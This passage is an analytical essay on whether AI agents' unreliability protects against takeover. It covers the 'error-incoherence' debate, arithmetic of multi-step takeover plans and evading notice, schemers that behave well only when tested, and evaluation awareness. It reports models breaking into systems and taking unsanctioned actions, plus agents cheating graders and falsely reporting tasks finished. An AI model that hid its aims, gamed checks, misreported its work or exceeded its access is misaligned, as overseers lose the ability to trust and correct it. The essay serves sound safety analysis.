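Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is simpler to interpret when an agent either passes or fails a test. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent that passes with probability p has an error of 1 − p, a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over a set of tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run would pass a test that the first run failed. A high value therefore means that most failures are erratic and would often disappear on a rerun.

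### Longer work and more random errors

The study mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind today's models. They answered multiple-choice questions in science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), repaired real software (SWE-bench), and answered safety questions on subjects such as their own survival. They attempted each item at least 30 times.

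On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every try at a question about being disconnected.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared the longer and shorter answers to each question. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but was about as accurate. One critic on LessWrong suggested a cause unrelated to the model. A long chain of reasoning can justify more answers to a question than a short one, which may be able to justify only one or two.

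Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4. So although error-incoherence reliably rises with the length of reasoning, this doesn't show that working longer makes a model more erratic. A model may reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong.

Other researchers also find a lot of randomness in agents' failures. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents that operate desktop software can fail at a task they have already completed once. They traced this partly to ambiguous instructions and partly to agents behaving differently from one run to the next. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes failures to chance choices that take a capable agent off the productive route, after which it becomes less and less likely to recover. On METR's tasks,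 however, Zhao found that a model's runs at the same task usually all succeeded or all failed. The share of failures that are random probably depends a good deal on the kind of task.

### Why a better model can get a worse score

Model size had mixed effects. Among the Qwen3 models on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed flat or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, while Meta's Llama 3 models showed no rise. The Qwen3 models' accuracy improved with size even on the hardest questions.

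The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argued that the paper's measure of coherence is a poor guide to danger. The measure classes a broken model that always gives the same answer as coherent, and a nearly flawless model as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, even if that model could outwit everyone. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, accepted the first point. On the second, he replied that people would still be better off with such a model, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time.

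The arithmetic of pass-or-fail scoring supports both complaints. An agent that always fails a test scores 0, and one that passes it 99% of the time scores 0.99.

Under the scoring that Hägele and colleagues used for the open models, a question that a model usually gets right adds almost nothing to its bias. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) showed that this property could by itself produce the apparent rise in incoherence with model size. Because its bias is so small, a model that is right eight times in nine gets an incoherence score of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125. A model that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores 0.940, so it counts as slightly more coherent than the one that is usually right.

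Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of times a model departs from its usual answers divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The smaller one always fails five questions and gets each of the others right six times in ten. It gives 70 wrong answers, of which 20 are departures from its usual answer, so it scores 0.29. The larger one always fails one question and gets each of the others right eight times in ten. It gives 28 wrong answers, of which 18 are departures, so it scores 0.64. The larger model's error-incoherence is more than double the smaller one's, although it is wrong less than half as often and departs from its usual answers slightly less often.

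Graham and colleagues also applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in all three families. The larger models were therefore more consistent by these measures, so the rise with size looks mostly like an artefact of the ratio. The finding about length is harder to dismiss as an artefact, because the ratio rose even though models are less accurate on questions that take them longer, which should lower it.

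A coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference, so Graham and colleagues also built their own test of 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers. They asked each question 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. One question asked what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

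Models that researchers had deliberately trained into bad habits did much worse. One that had learned to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for misaligned AI, but the models may reveal little about an agent that steadily pursues a wrong goal. The result for ordinary models is also limited, because they gave single replies rather than acting over many steps. Graham and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove that a model is coherent.

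### What is left after averaging

Hägele and colleagues also combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers combined, bias did not change, and error-incoherence dropped.

The same thing happens to the pricing agent if its owner runs it 16 times independently and charges the average price. The last two rows of the table assume that prices follow a bell curve.

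| | One run | Average of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that a price is too high | 69% | 98% |
| Chance that 20 prices in a row are too high | 1 in 1,600 | 63% |

The systematic error is the same size as before. Customers still overpay by 20 cents on average, and a typical price is now much closer to $10. But the agent now overcharges almost every time, so any outcome that requires 20 overcharges in a row has gone from very unlikely to likely.

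This supports the worry in one respect. If the overcharge were a hidden aim, the averaging that cut the total error to a quarter would also have made the agent pursue that aim dependably. But the averaging would not have created the aim, and we can't conclude from the numbers that there is one. Averaging also made the overcharge easier to detect, because a typical averaged price is two standard deviations above $10, while a typical single price is only half a standard deviation above it.

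Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, saw something similar in real models. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems and took a majority vote among each model's answers. The more answers they included in the vote, the more the remaining failures clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Another model kept converting cups to teaspoons without being asked. These errors are systematic, but they clearly don't come from the models pursuing a goal. The clustering also helped the researchers find failures and, in the best case, estimate a model's failure rate with 156 times fewer model calls.

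Random errors can be purposeful too. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. If each of those runs counts as a failure, a rerun would have avoided it 79% of the time, and error-incoherence is 0.79. By this measure the failures were mostly random, yet the worst run involved fake accounts and malicious code, and Mythos 5's behavior in it was persistent by any ordinary standard.

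The measure misses this because it compares runs with each other and does not assess how the actions within a run fit together. In a comment on the critical post, one of the researchers acknowledged that they had studied only consistency across samples, and that calling it "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion.

Making Mythos 5 more consistent could have reduced the attacks or increased them, depending on the method. A vote among its runs would have favoured the other 34, in which it did not attack, but training that rewarded only retrieving the data might have made the attacks more common.

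### Whether a systematic error is a goal

To study goals more directly, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of many starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

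Learning the right target first would be reassuring, since an agent would have the right aim before it was competent enough to be dangerous. The critic replied that the small models' bias came from inability, not from trying to reach some other point, and that their errors are therefore no guide to misaligned AI. Sohl-Dickstein was unsure what the critic meant by "propensity", since inability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. A commenter who defended the paper thought the experiment was still some evidence that models learn the right target first.

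The critic has the stronger argument here. The maths errors that Kim and colleagues report show how easily a bias can arise without an aim behind it. In the optimizer experiment, every training example headed for the right point, so the model had no wrong aim to learn. The experiment therefore cannot show what a model learns when its reward is flawed.

Hägele and colleagues partly anticipate this. They divide bias into the model's deviation from its training objective and the objective's deviation from what people intended. They worry that as models improve, variance and the first kind of bias will shrink toward zero, leaving the second kind as the main source of error. An agent would then reliably do what its developers had mistakenly rewarded. This is close to the worry about reliability, and it is why they want relatively more work on flawed rewards.

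The critic also thought the paper had excluded by assumption schemers, which are models that behave well during tests so that they can act differently later. The critic told a commenter who defended the paper that a schemer could look friendly and incoherent while being measured. Sohl-Dickstein thought schemers counted as systematic error, because a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people do not want. Both can be right, because a schemer's harmful acts would count as systematic error if researchers could observe them, but a schemer would avoid committing them on a test with known answers.

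The critic also pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. A commenter found it ridiculous to suggest that agents were becoming less coherent while the industry competed to lengthen the tasks they could finish. Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies work to lower the total error rate, not to change how it divides into bias and variance. He agreed that better models will come closer to the outcomes they were trained for, but said the paper is only about what their remaining failures will look like.

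This is a fair defence of the paper, but it limits how reassuring the result is. Whether a long plan succeeds depends on how many errors there are, whatever share of them is random. If the pricing agent's squared bias and variance both fell to a hundredth of their current values, its error-incoherence would still be 0.8, but its prices would typically be within a few cents of $10. Some reliability methods, such as voting, also change the share of error that is random.

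Commenters pointed out other cases where variation doesn't indicate confusion. In many games, the best strategy is to choose moves at random with the right odds, so a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game. Another commenter thought it obvious that random mistakes make up a larger share of errors on harder tasks, since difficulty causes mistakes but gives no reason for deliberate misbehaviour to increase.

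The two sides came closer to agreeing on a more abstract argument. The paper observes that almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed goal. The critic replied that the same is true of producing grammatical English, which models do easily because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. But work on reliability is this kind of effort, so the argument gives little reason to expect agents to stay erratic.

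Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, calling parts of the post sloppy, and the team has since narrowed its wording. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence". The blog post originally had a heading denying that scale implies "supercoherence". In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues write only that scale does not imply more coherent errors, and they describe their results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures.

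### Power without coherence

The paper grew out of Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, which included a survey in which raters judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. One commenter rewrote the essay's argument from an amoeba's point of view. The amoeba reasons that humans pose no great threat because their aims conflict, but people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain. The commenter concluded that incoherence protects the weaker party only if it grows fast enough to cancel the stronger party's extra power, which the survey could not show.

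Another reply was that companies select agents for getting things done, which depends on intelligence multiplied by coherence. An agent too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete with steadier agents for work. If so, the market will remove this kind of incoherence whether or not safety researchers help.

Evidence that intelligence and coherence were rising together would change Sohl-Dickstein's mind. He wrote that people should then worry that the resulting systems might have the more frightening kind of misalignment. On Graham and colleagues' four measures, larger models do answer more consistently. Consistent answers to multiple-choice questions are far from the single-minded pursuit of a goal that he had in mind, but they are no longer reassuring.

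### Three failures in one number

Another reader of the paper, writing on LessWrong, thinks error-incoherence mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a company's live database. An order not to touch the database, which the agent read early in its work, may have stopped influencing it thousands of words later. The agent may never have known the database was live, because it didn't look or ask. Or it may have taken everything into account and deleted the database anyway, because its values were wrong for that situation.

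The writer suggests two tests to tell these apart. Researchers would first repeat the order just before the agent acts. If the agent now leaves the database alone, it had lost track of the order. If repeating the order makes no difference, they would give the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. If it asks and then leaves the database alone, it had failed to check. Failures that persist in both tests would point to a fault in the agent's values.

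The writer expects lost information to cause most of the random errors and to explain why they increase with task length. Errors from failures to check and from faulty values should be about as common on long tasks as on short ones. Faulty values would be the rarest cause so far, although most alignment research concentrates on them. The writer did not test these predictions.

The tests would show how much making an agent more reliable could reduce its misbehaviour. Mythos 5 would be a good subject because it often attacked even when it could recognise the harm if asked. If a reminder just before the attack stopped the model, steadier attention would make it safer, but if the reminder did nothing, steadier attention would probably make its attacks more effective.

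The writer still wants developers to make agents more coherent, because current agents mostly mean well in suitable settings and cause harm by blundering. But the writer concedes that this probably won't always be true, and that people may one day regret having made agents coherent enough to scheme.

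## Whether unreliability protects against AI takeover

Premise 3 of the worry is that unreliability currently limits what a misaligned agent could do. The argument is that a harmful plan with many steps fails if any essential step fails, and that a visible failure alerts people, who can stop the agent before it tries again.

### A plan of twenty steps

Suppose a takeover plan has 20 steps and any failure ends it. The chances of success at each step multiply, as they do in ordinary tasks, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the plan 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time.

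Ordinary tasks are more forgiving, because an agent can usually retry a failed step. An agent with a secret plan can do the same only if nobody notices the failure. If it keeps trying until it succeeds or someone notices and stops it, its chance of getting past a step is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the chance that each try works, and q is the chance that people notice a failed try. The table gives the chance of completing all 20 steps.

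| Tries that work | People notice every failure | They notice half | They notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

An agent that fails one try in 20 is caught about as often as one that fails one try in 200, if people notice only a tenth of the first agent's failures and all of the second's. An agent's errors therefore protect people much less when nobody is watching closely.

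### Repeated attempts and careful agents

A low chance of success is less reassuring when an agent can make many attempts. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If people stop all further attempts after the first failure, the chance stays at 1%. If they notice only one failure in ten, and stop further attempts once they notice one, the chance is about 9%.

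Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently. If the plan includes a step that the model cannot do, every attempt will fail. Zhao found that a model's runs at a task usually all succeed or all fail, which suggests that such shared failures are common. Shared weaknesses would lower the 63%, although agents that learned from earlier failures could raise it again.

A capable agent may also check its own work. People make mistakes constantly, yet some work undercover for years or organise coups. These people take more care when a mistake would be serious, consult each other and behave normally until they have an unusually good opportunity. An agent could likewise be careless in most of its work and careful in the few steps that might expose it. Anyone judging by its average error rate would then overestimate how much its unreliability protects people.

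Checking takes computation, which people might notice. In Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi experiment, cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1% would require a lead only one and a half times as large in each vote, so the added reliability would take little extra computation. But that puzzle was unusually easy to check. If computation instead rose in proportion to reliability, the same cut would take ten times as much, which would be much harder to hide.

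### Keeping an aim secret

Concealment may require more reliability than the rest of a takeover plan. If a widely used model had a hidden aim and revealed it in one of every 100,000 conversations, it would reveal the aim about ten times in a million conversations. To have a 90% chance of never revealing it in those million conversations, the model could slip only about once in every ten million. A slip would expose the model only if people recognised it, though, and a model that had the aim in only a few settings would have fewer chances to reveal it.

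Agents' difficulty hiding misbehaviour could outlast the other protections, because companies have little reason to fix it. They want agents that finish long tasks and that outsiders cannot trick, but neither goal requires an agent to hide an aim from its own developer. Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from reviewers, which made recent incidents easier to notice. However, agents may get better at this without anyone seeking it, and Mythos 5.1 was already unusually good at completing secret side tasks unnoticed.

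### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) examines whether its models' misalignment could lead to catastrophic harm. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to act without people noticing. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects them everywhere. It is less confident in its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly as models grow.

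In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

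METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic was checking it.

METR's judgement only partly supports premise 3, because limited capabilities include missing skills as well as errors in using the skills a model has. If missing skills were the main obstacle, making the models more consistent would have removed little of the protection.

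### How quickly the limit can move

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. Its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help.

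Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours for the first model to 15.4 for the second, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to hold for much longer. Twelve successes in a row don't prove perfect reliability, since an agent with a true success rate of 78% would manage them about one time in 20. But chance cannot plausibly explain the change from no successes to success in every completed run.

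Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company.

The lack of a security team matters most for premise 3. In an earlier report on AI trends, the AI Security Institute noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In the formula above, q was effectively zero, so a failed step wasted some of the agents' time and money but could not expose them. The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that errors no longer stop leading agents from finishing this kind of long task. It provides little evidence about whether those errors would reveal the agents to defenders, and breaking into one network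 is far short of a takeover.

An older AISI test shows how a modest drop in errors could change the outcome. It simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. If every step were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, the success rate per step would have risen from 96.3% to 98.4%. Ten attempts per version is a small sample, so luck may explain some of the difference.

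Greater skill probably explains part of the progress too. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, found signs of both. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did worse when tasks required sustained coherence over a long period. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better at such work, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on scenarios that require an agent to plan, adapt and recover from failures. But Astra was also better than Sol at finding unknown flaws in real systems, succeeding on 63% of the easiest challenges compared with 14%. No published result shows how much each cause contributed.

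Forecasts of how long the protection will last have not held up well either. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded that rate.

### Three reasons the risk grows with capability

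Reliability bears differently on each of the three reasons that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives for why misalignment risk grows with capability.

The first danger is that a more capable model is more likely to strategically deceive its developers without their detecting it or training it out. Greenblatt links this to reasoning that people cannot read, and expects developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over long tasks, which makes such misalignment more likely. Reliability work adds to this danger if it uses that kind of training, but not if it changes only the software around the model.

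The second is that people will give more capable models more work and wider access. Greater reliability directly encourages this by removing much of the reason for caution.

Third, more capable models are better at gaining power. Greenblatt divides this ability into what a model could do within its assigned work, whether it could escape its developer's control, and whether it could then take over. Reliability probably matters most within assigned work, because a model that slowly sabotaged safety research would need to make many small changes unnoticed, and a single careless one could expose it. A takeover would also require outcompeting people, and eliminating careless mistakes would not by itself give an agent that ability.

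Greenblatt expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, though he is less sure of this if people can still read models' reasoning. If he is right, there will be a period when some models would try to undermine people's control but could not yet succeed. Premise 3 matters most during that period. Reliability work could shorten it by making such attempts more likely to succeed, leaving people less time to learn from failed ones.

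### Failures as early warnings

People might take the danger of misaligned agents more seriously after seeing one fail. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right, its first attempt at the 20-step plan has a 64% chance of failing. That chance falls to 18% if it gets 99% of its steps right, and to 2% if it gets 99.9% right. People would therefore be much less likely to get a warning before a very reliable misaligned agent first succeeded.

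Visible failures changed how AI companies acted in 2026. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The company blamed the break-ins on poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents accompanying earlier models, but the incidents seem to have made them more urgent.

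But most of these warnings came from agents working persistently on their assigned tasks, not from erratic failures. People discovered the misbehavior because the agents left plenty of evidence. Making such agents less likely to lose track of a task would not have removed that evidence. The warnings would disappear if agents became better at hiding what they had done or stopped misbehaving.

Erratic failures can also reveal that an agent has too much access. Replit's separation of development databases from live ones, for example, limits what either an erratic or a misaligned agent could delete. Without such failures, companies might have left this kind of access in place until an agent deliberately misused it.

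A visible failure does not help if nobody looks for it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. The search had missed some records, and the company did not find a fourth break-in, from January, until August.

Frequent accidents can make it even harder to recognise a warning. Suppose a company's monitoring flags 1,000 strange acts a month, of which 990 are accidents and ten are deliberate and serve a hidden aim. An investigator who picks one at random has a 1% chance of finding a deliberate act. If reliability work removed 99% of the accidents but none of the deliberate acts, the chance would rise to about 50%. Even someone who cares only about takeover therefore has a good reason to remove accidents, provided the same work does not also help agents conceal deliberate acts.

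### Catastrophe without a plan

Errors hinder plans with many steps, but a disaster may require only one action. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data and backups in nine seconds, without first having to get 20 steps right in a row.

Repetition makes this kind of failure more likely. Suppose an agent controls the equipment at a chemical plant and makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a deadly release. On average, one plant would have such an accident about every three years, and 100 plants would have one about every ten days. The agent could cause these accidents without having a goal or being able to finish a long task, as long as it controlled something dangerous and nothing blocked its bad decisions.

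An incoherent system could also cause a catastrophe through a series of harmful acts that serve no single goal. A powerful enough one might be worse for people than a system that steadily pursued a slightly wrong goal, because few of the things it might do would happen to leave people safe. Its actions might interfere with each other, but that would protect people only if it happened before the damage was done.

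Most accidents are less serious than a takeover because people remain in control afterwards and can repair the damage. They are also happening now, while a takeover remains uncertain. Nobody can estimate either well enough to calculate how many accidents would be worth accepting for a lower risk of takeover. But unreliability is a poor safeguard, because it makes accidents more likely and protects less whenever developers improve their agents for commercial reasons. Restricting what an agent can access would reduce both dangers without depending on the agent to make mistakes.

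## Whether reliable agents are easier to oversee

If people can't count on an agent's mistakes to protect them, they have to oversee it. Defenders of reliability work say that a reliable agent is easier to oversee because tests show how it will behave, engineers can reproduce its faults, people can use its stated confidence to decide when to check, and fewer false alarms leave more attention for real ones. This holds only if the agent behaves in use as it does in tests and people keep paying attention.

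### How many tests it takes to find a fault

If a fault appears at random in a share f of runs, the chance that it appears at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When f is one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Even after 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could plausibly be nearly one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 requests a day would fail almost 100 times a day.

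If an agent deletes a customer's record whenever the surname contains an apostrophe, a single test with such a name reveals the fault. Consistency alone therefore lets testers use their 3,000 runs to try 3,000 different conditions once each, instead of trying one condition 3,000 times.

If no test includes a name with an apostrophe, however, the testers will never see the fault, no matter how consistent the agent is or how many runs they do. Choosing test tasks at random from real use could reveal the fault, but if one customer in 1,000 has such a name, the testers again need about 3,000 runs.

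Consistency therefore helps most with conditions that people think to test. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that no finite set of tests can establish how often a general-purpose system fails, because people can give it effectively unlimited inputs. Testing is still useful, and Navaie compares it to clinical trials, which make claims about treatments more reliable even though they cannot cover every kind of patient.

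### Fixing the faults people can see

Rabanser's team makes a good case that an agent is easier to repair when it always fails on the same tasks. Engineers can study those tasks and block the agent from attempting them until they find a fix. But when the fix is more training, the agent may learn to pass the test without losing the underlying fault.

In Redwood Research's 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes how this could happen across a whole company. Developers keep the training methods that produce well-behaved products. This favours models that really are well behaved, but it also favours models that cheat in training without letting it show in use, which would include a schemer.

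In Greenblatt's experience, AI systems are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially where quality is hard to check. He saw agents stop early and report that they had finished, play down problems, and cheat on very hard tasks without making the cheating clear. Using a second AI model as a reviewer helped, but the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating.

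He blames the behaviour on training that rewarded whatever looked successful to the grader, and doesn't think these agents had a coherent hidden goal. His impressions come mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced, and from long unattended runs on unusually hard tasks. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but expected it to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

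If Greenblatt is right, people may overestimate how reliable agents have become, because they mostly judge an agent by how its work looks. The risk is greatest for work without checkable answers, which in his view includes much safety research.

### Whether an agent's confidence shows when to check

Agents' stated confidence is still a poor guide to which work needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues found that it had generally become a better guide on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it had become worse in some of the newest models.

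Asking directly may work better than waiting for a warning. When an agent had reported a task as finished and Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it would typically admit that it had not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with its models, found that its coding agent, Claude Code, also raises some doubts unprompted. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments.

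These signals are about whether the task will succeed. An agent with a hidden aim could be perfectly calibrated about its assigned work without revealing that aim.

### When a model recognises a test

Many current models can tell tests from real use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models using probes, simple programs that look for a pattern in a model's internal signals, and found a difference between test prompts and real ones in all six. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

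Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages noting that it was in a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result, in which suppressing a model's internal signals linked to recognising a test led to more misbehaviour. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were in a test.

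Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined how Gemini behaved in three sets of artificial scenarios. In one, the model has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but can cheat by opening the file that contains it. Gemini behaved better when its reasoning treated a scenario as a trap or a safety test, but it behaved unethically more often than usual when it took the scenario for a puzzle or fiction. The researchers had no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour, and they noted that a model that slips into solving puzzles during a test might do the same in real use.

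The Gemini results suggest that the misbehaviour seen in tests could be higher or lower than what occurs in use. This weakens the common assumption that test results at least give a minimum, which would hold if models only ever behaved better under test. Companies still rely heavily on such tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about releasing models to risk thresholds that tests inform. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

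Greater consistency does nothing to close a gap between tests and use, since an agent can be consistent within each.

### Predicting a consistent deceiver

An agent might handle customer data properly whenever it suspects a test, and secretly copy the data elsewhere whenever it is sure that the customers are real. Anyone who knew this rule could predict the agent perfectly. Overseers who had seen only the tests would wrongly predict that it would handle real customers' data properly, and its consistency would make them more confident with each clean test until they discovered the rule.

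Consistency helps engineers once they have discovered the problem. After catching the agent copying data once, they could recreate the conditions and see it happen again. They could then check whether a repair had worked, which would be much harder if the agent copied data only occasionally.

If an agent behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, how soon testers catch it depends on how well it recognises tests. If it mistakes one test in 100 for real use, testers need about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If it mistakes one in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Testers can improve their odds by making tests more realistic, and they can also watch the agent in real use, where it has no reason to behave well. Reliability work could make their job harder if it also taught the agent to judge its situation more accurately.

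A consistent deceiver is therefore predictable only to people who know, or can find, the condition that triggers its deception. Consistent behaviour lets tests predict how an agent will behave in use if its faults don't involve deception, as with the apostrophe fault, but not if the agent is deceptive, which is the case that matters most to the worry about takeover.

### How people watch machines that rarely fail

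People had trouble supervising reliable machines long before AI agents existed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts several classic studies. Between 1948 and 1950 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch for a rare signal and found that they became much worse at spotting it within the first half hour. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that designers leave people to step in when a machine fails, though a machine that usually works gives them little practice at doing so. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues tested people on a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to warn its users of a problem, they missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people working without the aid.

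An unreliable machine can also make people less attentive. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, paused so often for minor faults that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue. They also pressed it when the machine was delivering massive overdoses, and patients died.

The Therac-25 case supports the claim that fewer false alarms leave more attention for real ones, while Mackworth's and Skitka's results count against it. Removing false alarms makes each remaining alarm more likely to be real, but it also gives people less reason to keep looking for problems that set off no alarm. A reliable agent would therefore help more if people only had to respond to alarms than if they had to notice trouble themselves.

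### How people supervise AI agents

Users of AI agents hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many problems users missed.

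*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests some were looking less closely.

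The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent and, once per session, replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check run by another AI model blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well in long sessions.

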